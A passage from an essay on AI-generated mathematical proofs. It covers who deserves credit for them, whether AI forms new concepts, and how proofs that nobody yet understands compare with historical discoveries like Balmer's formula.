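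The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, says that credit for a result belongs to people, because AI depends on their collective labour. The mathematician Tim Gowers agrees that OpenAI's model used difficult human mathematics to refute the unit distance conjecture. But he points out that nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he doesn't think anyone should.

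A sceptic can still argue that AI has only combined existing concepts and has never formed a new one. This would fit the abstraction barrier, and most of these results are compatible with the claim. The Riemann proof may be an exception, but mathematicians can't tell until they understand it.

Some of the results explain nothing. AlphaEvolve's list of 48 multiplications doesn't show why 48 is possible, and nobody has yet found an explanation in Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is.

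The proof of problem 1196, by contrast, shows that the sum is limited to about 1 because it is, in effect, a probability. This explanation is hard to vary, since a random walk that could visit two members of the set would no longer give the bound. It therefore seems to be a good explanation by Deutsch's own test, at least within mathematics. A language model produced the proof, though people had to clean it up.

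People also make discoveries they can't explain. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off, but nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr did in 1913. Balmer's formula was still a discovery, and it gave Bohr something to explain. AI can now produce such results much faster than people can explain them. In a few cases, researchers have started to catch up by writing shorter versions of the AI's proofs. Buzzard and his colleagues still consider it an open question whether AI can also build the kind of theory that makes a whole group of results understandable.
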